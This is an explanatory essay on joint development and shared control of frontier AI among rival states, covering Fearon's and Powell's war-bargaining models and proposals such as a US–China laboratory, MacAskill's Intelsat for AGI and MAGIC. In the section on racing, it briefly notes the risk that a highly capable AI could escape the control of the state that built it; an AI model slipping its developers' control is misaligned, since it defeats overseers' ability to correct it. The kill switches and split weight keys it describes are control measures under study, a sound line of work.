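# Joint development and shared control of frontier AI as a commitment between rival states

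## What problem is shared control meant to solve?

Joint development of frontier AI is a proposal for several states, including rivals, to fund, staff and build one AI project together. Shared control means the rules and devices that would stop any one of those states from running, changing or taking the resulting system alone. Most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China. The proposal responds to the worry that one country may pull so far ahead in AI that it can dictate terms to the other, and that the other has little reason to believe a promise of restraint.

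Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Developers need compute, meaning those chips and the data centres around them, both to train a model and to run copies of it. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that copying a finished model costs nothing, so a leader could immediately give a laggard an equally capable one. But a state with the same model and a ten-thousandth of the compute could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies, so sharing the model alone would not make the two states equal.

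People disagree widely about how fast AI will keep improving. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that estimates have shortened quickly in recent years, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few believing it has already arrived. More than half of the survey's respondents also thought there was at least an even chance that, once AI reached that level, technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. Sceptics of such forecasts reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.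 For the problem that shared control is meant to solve, the speed of the change matters more than its date.

### Two reasons why rational states fight

War is expensive, so two states that foresee its outcome should be able to agree on something close to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) found two convincing explanations for why states that reason well and act as single units sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

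One problem shared control could solve is a dispute over facts. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each gains by bluffing. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had far better intelligence about the military balance in Northeast Asia than Russia's did. Russian leaders thought Japan was too weak to insist on much. Japan could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it meant to win might have spoiled Japan's plan. Better information that both sides could trust would have narrowed this kind of disagreement.

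The other answer is a commitment problem. Both sides agree on the facts and understand each other's motives. Both would prefer some deal to war, but one side will later have the power and a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon's main case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still has good odds. In his account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no invasion.

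Before 1914, for example, German leaders saw Russian military power growing and expected Russia to pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans at the expense of their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation to avoid an attack, but Fearon wrote that such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". This reasoning probably made German leaders more willing to run risks that arose for other reasons, though Fearon did not claim that it caused the war by itself.

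The distinction matters because inspection and intelligence can settle a dispute over facts but may do little for a commitment problem, and can even bring war closer. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939. As the British government became more certain about Hitler's aims, it became more convinced that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Powell also shows that several apparently different commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the balance of power.

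### A worked example

Suppose that two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each values next period's prize at d times this period's. With d = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. Whoever wins a war keeps the entire prize from then on, and fighting costs the declining state c, once. Its chance of winning is p1 now and p2 from the next period onward. Fearon stated his condition in terms of the rising state's chances. Rewritten for the declining state, it makes war the better choice when

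p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d) + (1 − d)²·c

If p1 = 0.5 and c = 1, war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. To prevent an attack, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize this period, worth 1, because it cannot commit to later concessions. From the next period it will leave the declining state only what a war would then bring, 10·p2 − 1, which the one-period wait reduces by a tenth. Peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × (10·p2 − 1) = 0.1 + 9·p2 to the declining state, which is less than 4 once p2 is below about 0.43. A fall in its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to make war now the better choice.

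In a case with a steeper fall, the declining state's chance of winning drops to 0.2, and war costs the rising state 1 as well. Both states prefer an even split for ever, which would give each of them 5, to fighting now, which would give each of them 4. But one period later the rising state could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from a war, so it has no reason to settle for 5. In Fearon's model it takes nine-tenths of the prize in every later period. The declining state foresees this and attacks now.

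The figure of 0.43 depends on who sets the terms after the shift. Fearon let the rising state make the demands, so that state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell instead calculated the most that the rising state could credibly offer, which is everything above what it could get by fighting. With the same numbers, war then becomes attractive only when p2 falls below about 0.23.

| Declining state's later chance of winning (p2) | Value of peace if the rising state sets the terms (Fearon) | Value of peace on the best credible offer (Powell) | Value of war now |
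|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4 |

Whether the declining state attacks depends heavily on how fast it declines. If its chances fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in a single period, it attacks under either version. If the same fall is spread over six periods in steps of 0.05, it never attacks, even under Fearon's harsher terms, because at each step the rising state can offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. This is why the AI version of the argument relies so heavily on forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors.

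In this example, raising the cost of war, c, from 1 to 3 lowers Fearon's threshold only from 0.43 to 0.41. Powell noticed that this is because a state bears the cost once but receives benefits indefinitely, so the cost matters less the more patient the state is. He thought it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys some share f of the prize. For patient states, fighting is then worthwhile only if the odds would shift by more than f/(1 − f). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift must exceed 0.25. If it destroys more than a third, no shift from even odds is large enough. On this assumption, even a state in steep decline would need very strong reasons to start a war that might turn nuclear.

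### The argument applied to AI

Goldstein and Salib apply the reasoning almost directly to the United States and China. They argue that a country that falls behind midway through the race has a strong incentive to attack the leader, since this may be its last chance to prevent the leader's permanent military supremacy. An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, starts from Fearon's 1995 article and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capability can't be counted like missiles and that tests of it are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. In their account, this disagreement would arise at the same time as the fear of shifting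 power.

An attack of this sort could fall well short of an invasion. Karl Mueller lists missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage of the power supply and the assassination of researchers in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Some of these take few resources, and the attacker may hope to stay anonymous. A nuclear war would destroy too much of the prize to be worth starting, but a covert operation that set a rival back by a year might be worth it, and the danger would then lie in how the victim responds.

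Fearon himself doubts that p2 in the example would fall very far. In his chapter of the same volume, he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons, using the term broadly for anything from present models to superintelligence. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, whatever the attacker's drones or economy. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, an attacker would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and buried weapons all at once, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. Meanwhile, the threatened state can build more decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide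 weapons on the attacker's own territory.

He allows that an early lead in AI could help a state seize less important territory, and that a one-sided advantage in cyber operations could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a while. His argument is strongest where national survival is at stake, which is also where a state would have most reason to launch a preventive attack.

Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe. If a government thinks its rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence, the technical truth will not restrain it. Japan in 1941 shows that strategic desperation can drive a state into a disastrous war. But Mueller doubts that China's leaders would see it this way. They might be content to let American firms reach AGI first and then copy and apply the results, in which case espionage would serve them better than attack. They might also doubt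 that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built.

Opinions on the likelihood of preventive war therefore range from very high to very low, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Historical cases do not settle the question. Fearon's article quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but it also cites Jack Levy, who finds that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, identify a gap in the theory. The Fearon and Powell models predict that rising states will keep the peace and wait while they grow stronger, yet Germany and Japan went to war while they were weak and rising. Mueller also warns that a state with AGI might attack to keep its lead. So the laggard is not the only possible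 aggressor, though the worked example covers only the danger that it will attack.

Another RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes the race quite differently. In its model, two identical countries choose simultaneously whether to develop AGI at a careful or an accelerated pace. When the reward for arriving first outweighs the added risk, both tend to accelerate, even though both might be better off going slowly. Neither country is ahead, and neither can attack. Each is tempted to cheat now, while they are equally strong, so a reliable way of checking that both have slowed down would do much to solve the problem. A commitment problem would remain even with such checks, because the temptation comes later, when one side has become stronger and the other can no longer do much about it.

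### Why a promise falls short, and what shared control would change

The leader's simplest remedy would be a promise. Patell and Guest examine one in which the United States commits not to threaten the survival of other nations, even if powerful AI gave it the means. They define powerful AI as systems that outperform people across most or all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition of AGI above.

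They identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is Powell's mechanism again. A government can stake its reputation or money on a promise, but the stake must outweigh what a dominant power could gain by breaking its word, and a stake that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was dominant and then break its promise. The second, the type shift problem, is that officials leave office, and those who stay may change their minds once dominance is within reach, so a sincere commitment from one administration is weak evidence about what the next will do.

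Patell and Guest think a modest reassurance could be enough to keep a rival from attacking if the rival doubts that AI can deliver lasting dominance or that the United States would abuse it. In the worst case, where one side is certain to gain a decisive advantage, they think credible restraint would be difficult and might need technical breakthroughs.

Shared control is meant to act on a different term in the inequality by keeping p2 from falling, whereas a promise of restraint concerns only what the stronger state does after p2 falls. If both rivals have the same system at the same time, and neither can run it without the other, neither gains the advantage that would tempt it to break its word. The odds could still shift somewhat. In the worked example, even on Fearon's harsher terms, it would be enough to keep the declining state's chances from dropping below 0.43 in one step. Goldstein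 and Salib's proposal for a joint laboratory rests on this logic. Both countries would obtain the most powerful systems together, so the existing balance would survive.

The idea predates AI. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. He interpreted the European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals matching gains, and sometimes did.

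Shared control is also an agreement between the same states, however, and no authority stands above them to enforce it. Powell's analysis suggests where such an agreement would be weakest. In the model that Powell takes over from Fearon, states bargaining over a source of power, such as land, never fight if they can divide it finely enough that each transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Bargaining can break down when a small transfer changes those odds sharply, as when a border moves past a mountain ridge that commands the valley beyond. Model weights are an extreme case. A member that copied them, and had the compute to run them, would gain the whole system at once, and its partners' odds could collapse within one period. The better the joint system became, the more a member would gain by copying it, so members would have to remain willing to stay despite a growing temptation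 to leave or seize the project. Rivals who cannot trust a promise about AI would need some reason to trust the joint project instead, and that reason would have to lie in how they build and govern it.

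## What forms of joint project have been proposed?

Rival governments have not yet trained a frontier model together. They have cooperated on AI mainly through joint tests and new forums. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development. Plans to build AI jointly are still only proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a wider set of proposals for international control of compute and finds that they are at a conceptual or early negotiating stage and depend on technical tools that are not yet reliable enough to enforce a treaty.

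The plans differ in whether the members are allies or rivals, what they share (research, ownership, compute, weights or the power to stop the project), and whether anyone else may train frontier models. For the commitment problem, the most important difference is what a member could do alone with the finished system. Some plans give every member a working copy, while others are meant to prevent any member from using the system unless enough of its partners agree.

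### A copy for each side

Goldstein and Salib would give the United States and China each a copy of the jointly developed AI. They reject two simpler remedies. The first is for both countries to give up frontier AI. They think neither would agree, because it would lose new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, whereas a state that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the money on something else. The second is for the two governments to promise to share each new model, but either could secretly build a better one and hand over an inferior one.

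One proposal is to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. OpenAI and DeepSeek, for example, might combine into "OpenSeek", with both governments channelling their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model, then fine-tune it (train it further to adjust its behaviour) into an American and a Chinese version suited to each country's politics and values. The two countries would split the compute for running the models roughly equally. As long as the joint laboratory remained the best in the world, each government would know that it had the best AI available.

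Giving each government a copy of the jointly developed model removes much of the reason to steal the weights, because both sides already have them. Each government could use its copy for anything, including war, without asking the other. The balance would therefore depend on the two sides being equally strong, as it does now between nuclear powers.

Keeping the two governments equal would be difficult. Goldstein and Salib do not ask for a ban on other frontier training, so either government could hold back some of its best researchers and data centres for a secret project that used everything the joint laboratory had learned. Pooling most of the money and talent would make a secret project harder to do well, but not impossible.

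An equal split of compute is also a problem because the United States has far more than China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent and China's at 15. If the split covered all of both countries' compute, each would have 45 per cent, and the United States would have to give up 30 points of its share or wait for China to build as much. If it covered only the laboratory's own machines, the United States could run its copy on its other machines and would keep most of its lead.

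### Use by no member alone

The most detailed plan of the other kind is the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", set out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI. He modelled it on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. He expects to be wrong about many of the specifics but hopes that a concrete design will be easier to criticise. His definition of AGI is stricter than the one used here because it also requires the system to do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

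Nine states would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries and very large companies could join later by buying equity, though the companies would have no vote. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the design, which is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States decide the rest.

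Voting power would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have stopped training their own frontier models, and sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company does the work, what values and limits the AI is trained to follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

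The United States might be able to pass a major decision without any partner. The shares that companies buy carry no votes, and shares that the project has not yet sold may carry none either. If the whole 23 per cent fell into those two groups, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to pass a major decision. If every share carried a vote, it would fall almost 15 percentage points short.

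As a further safeguard, MacAskill would also require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The United States would then need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block a major decision. This rule is in his main proposal, but the draft treaty at the end of the note requires only two-thirds of the votes. Without the rule, the partners' say over major decisions could depend on who bought the shares.

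The physical controls treat the founders more equally. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill wants these controls to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. New Zealand's part of the weights would count as much as the United States', regardless of equity. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights against American wishes, though they would then need enough compute to run them.

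A veto over a shared system does little if a member can build another one. The Intelsat plan would therefore require members to get permission for any training run above 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and to accept oversight to show that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. The limits are narrow because Forethought's series favours restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting.

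The whole arrangement would be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, AI might already have changed what each of them could win by force, and in Powell's model, earlier deals are hardest to keep after such a change.

### One project for the world

Earlier plans were simpler and stricter. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments that signed the treaty would order cloud companies to block any training run elsewhere above a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's. The consortium would lower the limit as developers learned to do more with less compute.

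The facility would stand in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. They would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, the leading system of the time, and build more capable ones only after showing that the existing ones were safe. Any country could join the treaty, but fewer would take part in the research, because wider access would make secrets harder to keep. Members would first receive scientific discoveries such as new medicines. If the consortium later judged its general-purpose systems safe enough for members to use, the members would share the profits.

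Hausenloy and colleagues thought their proposal could begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, which a treaty could then link. They did not try to show that governments would accept the proposal. *Taking control* (2023) combined the same consortium with a global cap on compute.

A 2026 plan for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources also concentrates the work in a few places, but it focuses more on the organisation itself. The organisation would control most of the world's frontier compute and develop the most advanced models. States would use those models for approved purposes on machines that the organisation could monitor. Over time, they would regain control of more compute under quotas based partly on population and need.

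To stop the organisation from abusing this position, member states would hold remote off-switches for its data centres. They could use the switches if around 30 per cent of them agreed, though that figure is only illustrative. The data centres would also be built far from cities, so that a state could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people. The low threshold for using the switches would make it difficult for one government or a small bloc to protect a dangerous project, but it would also let a minority stop everyone's work to win a concession on something else. And because the plan relies on air strikes as its final safeguard, it leaves open the kind of attack that shared control should make unnecessary.

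### Pooled resources and shared ownership

In a memo published by an Oxford research centre in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers" pool compute, researchers and data in a few core facilities. They use the term for countries with plenty of AI talent and some compute, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The project would leave out both the United States and China. Bridge powers must otherwise either depend on foreign systems, whose owners could cut them off, or fall behind by not using them. Members would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them, and no member would have to stop training models elsewhere.

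The evidence that such a group could reach the frontier is mixed. The authors count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, so many of them would have to be persuaded to leave. The authors project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, which a group of rich countries could afford. But in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had compute equal to only about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The authors accept that keeping up would take much more investment, but argue that good models near the frontier would still give members more weight in negotiations. The partnership could make other countries less dependent on the two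 leaders, but it would not give either leader control over the other.

The open global investment model would change existing arrangements the least. Companies would keep developing AI, and people and governments worldwide, including rival governments, would buy shares in them. In one version, a single country could own up to about 20 per cent. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, and placing data centres in several countries would give it more to lose by breaking that promise.

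Shareholders would receive profits and a vote on company decisions, but not the model weights. The host government would still decide what the company could develop and sell. A Chinese state fund could therefore profit from an American AI company but be unable to stop Washington from using the company's models against China. Proponents of this arrangement accept that a rival with a large stake might still continue its own AI programme.

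### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

People have used the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for several of these ideas and for others that have little to do with shared control. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label, according to a comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on LessWrong. The post's author wrote the comment with the help of an AI model, so it is weak evidence for the details. The comment lists four meanings of the label: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models. The author would prefer an international inspection agency to any of them.

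In Europe, "CERN for AI" often refers to industrial policy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* takes up a call by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and presents the project as a way to build trustworthy AI and revive the European technology sector. An opinion article, *The European Commission is playing with words*, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN. Twelve countries founded CERN through a binding treaty because none could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone.

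Even the proposals closest to shared control differ on who gets the model. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described a single facility that would conduct all frontier training runs and share its models with other countries under the supervision of an inspection agency. Only countries that accepted verifiable limits on their use of compute could import large numbers of chips.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, imagines a small but growing coalition of companies and countries. It would start with secure chips and data centres, then work out how to make very capable AI safe, and only then build such systems. Removing the weights should require a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. The rest of the world would receive distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate the large one. Members could then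 use a good model freely while the best one stayed under joint control. He leaves many questions open, including which countries would join, how they would make decisions and whether other projects would continue alongside.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the phrase "CERN for AI" more loosely. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his remarks at Davos in January 2026, where he spoke of an international project in which the best researchers would take "the final steps" towards AGI together. He said he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one, and added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". He did not say who would own or control the result.

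### Allies or rivals

| Plan | Members | What they share | Can a member run the best model alone? | Ban on other frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | The United States and China | Staff, research, the model and compute to run it | Yes | None |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founders led by the United States; others may buy in | Equity, votes, parts of the weights, kill switches | No | Above 10^27 operations without approval |
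| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state that signs | One facility, its discoveries and later its profits | No | Above about 10^24 operations |
| International Organization Controlling Compute Resources | All leading AI states, if they agree | Most frontier compute, off-switches, monitored use | No | Yes, above a limit that falls over time |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Middle powers, without the United States or China | Compute, staff, data, costs | Members decide later | None |
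| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Profits and company votes | No | None in most versions |
| CERN for AI (Brundage) | A growing group of companies and countries | Secure data centres, safety research, then the model | No, only smaller versions | Left open |

The plan with the most detailed rules is an agreement among allies. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes joint development by a US-led partnership of allies, and relies on an international agency and a treaty on advanced chips to deal with other countries. MacAskill's Intelsat plan invites China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes that the United States would not accept that. As a later member, China would hold no part of the weights and have no access to the kill switches. Even if it bought all 23 per cent of the equity on offer, the nine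 founders voting together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds they need to overrule it.

If China stayed out and stopped training frontier models, it would receive cheap but restricted access to the AI, a small share of the profits and a commitment from the nine member governments not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Patell and Guest found this kind of promise the hardest to make credible.

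The partnership could also worsen China's position. MacAskill sees an advantage in pooling resources because it might give the project a larger lead over competitors, which would allow it to slow down at dangerous moments. In Fearon's model, a larger lead could also make China's chances in a war fall faster. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem. He lists as a drawback that the partnership is less likely to include China than a global project under the United Nations would be, and that racing or conflict might follow.

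China would gain some indirect protection. The founders could refuse to deploy a model for use against it, and the draft treaty suggests rules to keep the AI from being loyal to any single country. But those protections would work only if governments such as those of Japan, Australia and the Netherlands were willing to vote against the United States on China's behalf.

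## Why would the state in the lead agree to share?

In a joint project, the leading state hands over its best models and research methods at the start, but its benefits come over the following years as lower costs, a slower race and a rival with less reason to attack. The state that is behind gets its main benefit early. Once its researchers have learned how the leader trains its models, that knowledge can't be taken back, and their government can call them home and continue alone.

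Founding the project is therefore also a commitment problem, because the laggard may not keep its promise to stay. If a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning alone shared everything and its partner then left, the two would be in an even race. Scholars of business joint ventures call this a learning race, in which each partner tries to learn the other's skills first. The laggard fears that it will close its own programme and contribute money and staff, and that the leader will then leave once it is too far ahead to catch.

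### What the leader would gain

MacAskill's Forethought note has the fullest list of reasons for the United States to join, though he wrote it for a project with allies. One reason is to share the cost. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends hold, and he wants the project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Abecassis and colleagues projected only $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028, so the saving depends on whose forecast is right. Either way, a government that expects its own companies to win can let their investors pay.

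He also thinks the project would attract talent. Foreign researchers might hesitate to help build AGI if the United States would end up dominating their own countries, and American researchers might accept strict security rules more readily in an international project than in a national one. But a state confident in its lead can hire researchers individually. It would need the project to attract talent only if many researchers refused or their governments stopped them from going.

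The supply of chips is a stronger reason, because even a leader that expects to win needs chips to do so. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could promise the project priority access to chips and the machines that make them. They could also threaten to withhold both, or to supply China instead. However, it is American allies that hold this leverage. China's nearest equivalent is its supply of rare earths and other critical minerals, and the American and Chinese governments were still discussing American shortages of these in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

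MacAskill argues that an international project would be more legitimate than an American one and would make it harder for any one government to abuse AI. This might persuade a public or legislature that distrusts its own executive. But legitimacy matters least to a leading state that expects to win, and the officials who would otherwise control the system alone have the least reason to want extra checks.

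MacAskill lists threats as severe as cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He accepts that many of these look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that missing out could leave them powerless. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions and so would give up little by joining. It would have to give up far more in an equal partnership with China, so the inducements or threats would have to be much stronger.

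### The danger of racing

The reason that applies most directly to a rival is that the race may end badly for the winner. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Without defending either assumption, they argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

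Like Goldstein and Salib, Katzke and Futerman think a rival would have reason to attack before the leader gained a decisive advantage. They also see dangers for a leader that nobody attacks. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped too quickly for rivals to keep pace, and control is likely to be hardest during such a jump. Whoever controlled the system would also hold unprecedented power at home, which they think American democracy would probably not survive.

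A leader's answer depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is and how bad. Suppose winning alone is worth 1 to the leader, losing is worth 0, and an equal share of a joint project is worth 0.5. Let q be the leader's chance of winning if the race avoids disaster, r the chance that the race ends in war or loss of control, and L how far below losing such a disaster would be. Racing is then worth q(1 − r) − rL, and sharing is better when

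r > (q − 0.5) / (q + L)

| Leader's chance of winning (q) | Disaster no worse than losing (L = 0) | Disaster worth −1 (L = 1) | Disaster worth −5 (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 21% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 6% | 2% |

The percentages are the lowest risk of disaster at which the leader would do better to share. The calculation favors the joint project, because it assumes that the project carries no risk of disaster itself and that the partner never leaves. Even so, a leader that is sure of winning and thinks a disaster no worse than defeat would share only if the risk of disaster were almost one in two. A leader that fears human extinction might share at a risk of one in fifteen.

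In practice q and r are linked. Katzke and Futerman allow that a race might not provoke an attack if the rival did not understand the stakes, if the leader could keep its project secret, or if the rival thought it could still win. A leader that is almost certain to win probably faces a rival that has given up hope of catching up, so the leader's confidence is a reason to expect an attack. China does not seem to have given up. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said after the September 2026 summit that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thought this made talks on cooperation harder.

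The argument also supports remedies other than a joint laboratory. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back than race as long as it believes the other will hold back too. They propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, verified by inspections. They believe a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but this is doubtful while the same companies train commercial and frontier models on the same kinds of chips. Goldstein and Salib doubt that either country would agree to abstain.

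A trust dilemma also requires the leading state to prefer mutual restraint to winning. President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation of "super intelligence", its name for AI in general (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). A government that holds this view and believes it is ahead will not share Katzke and Futerman's view that the race is a trust dilemma.

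### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also share part of its technology if the laggard agreed to stay out of the most dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models this bargain on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them, and the nuclear powers promised help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances help explain this along with the treaty, and critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

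The model has two competitors whose knowledge grows at an uncertain pace. Small discoveries bring immediate benefits, though some harm everyone when first used. The first to reach a distant milestone, such as AI that transforms the economy, gains a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In each period the leader can choose to share some of its knowledge.

Paying the laggard to stay out often fails in this model. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge works better because the laggard remains able to return to the race, so the leader has to keep its side of the bargain to prevent the laggard from doing so. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can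 hold even when neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

Whether a deal is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When small advances are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are worth more and the final prize is also large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. If it is too close, it may prefer to try to win. Nobody has measured whether China's lag behind the United States falls within this range, and the model's units of research do not correspond to anything an inspector could count.

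The bargain falls short of shared control because the leader would still reach the milestone first, and the laggard's threat to resume racing would then no longer be effective. But the bargain could lead to a joint project. Stafford and Trager suggest defining what the leader must share as either all its research up to an agreed date or particular advances disclosed on a schedule.

The two states might enter a joint laboratory in stages. The leader could first share year-old research if the laggard admitted inspectors to its data centres. The two sides could then train a modest model together while the laggard moved staff and chips out of its national programme. After that, they would pool their best methods and split the keys to a frontier model. If the laggard left early, the leader would lose one instalment and could withhold the next. MacAskill would raise money in a similar way, selling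 equity in stages to pay for successive training runs.

Sharing in stages uses Powell's point that many small shifts in power are easier to bargain over than one large one. It works less well if AI improves so fast that each instalment is worth more than all the earlier ones together. The last instalment is also a problem, because the laggard has nothing left to wait for after receiving it. And the sides must agree on who moves first, a dispute that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

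The laggard also needs some protection while it waits. In Stafford and Trager's account, the leader keeps its commitments because the laggard can resume racing, but that ability also makes a leader afraid to share. Banning all training outside the project would ease the leader's fear, but it would also remove the laggard's threat to resume racing, so the laggard would have to rely on split keys and off-switches.

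### US–China talks in late 2026

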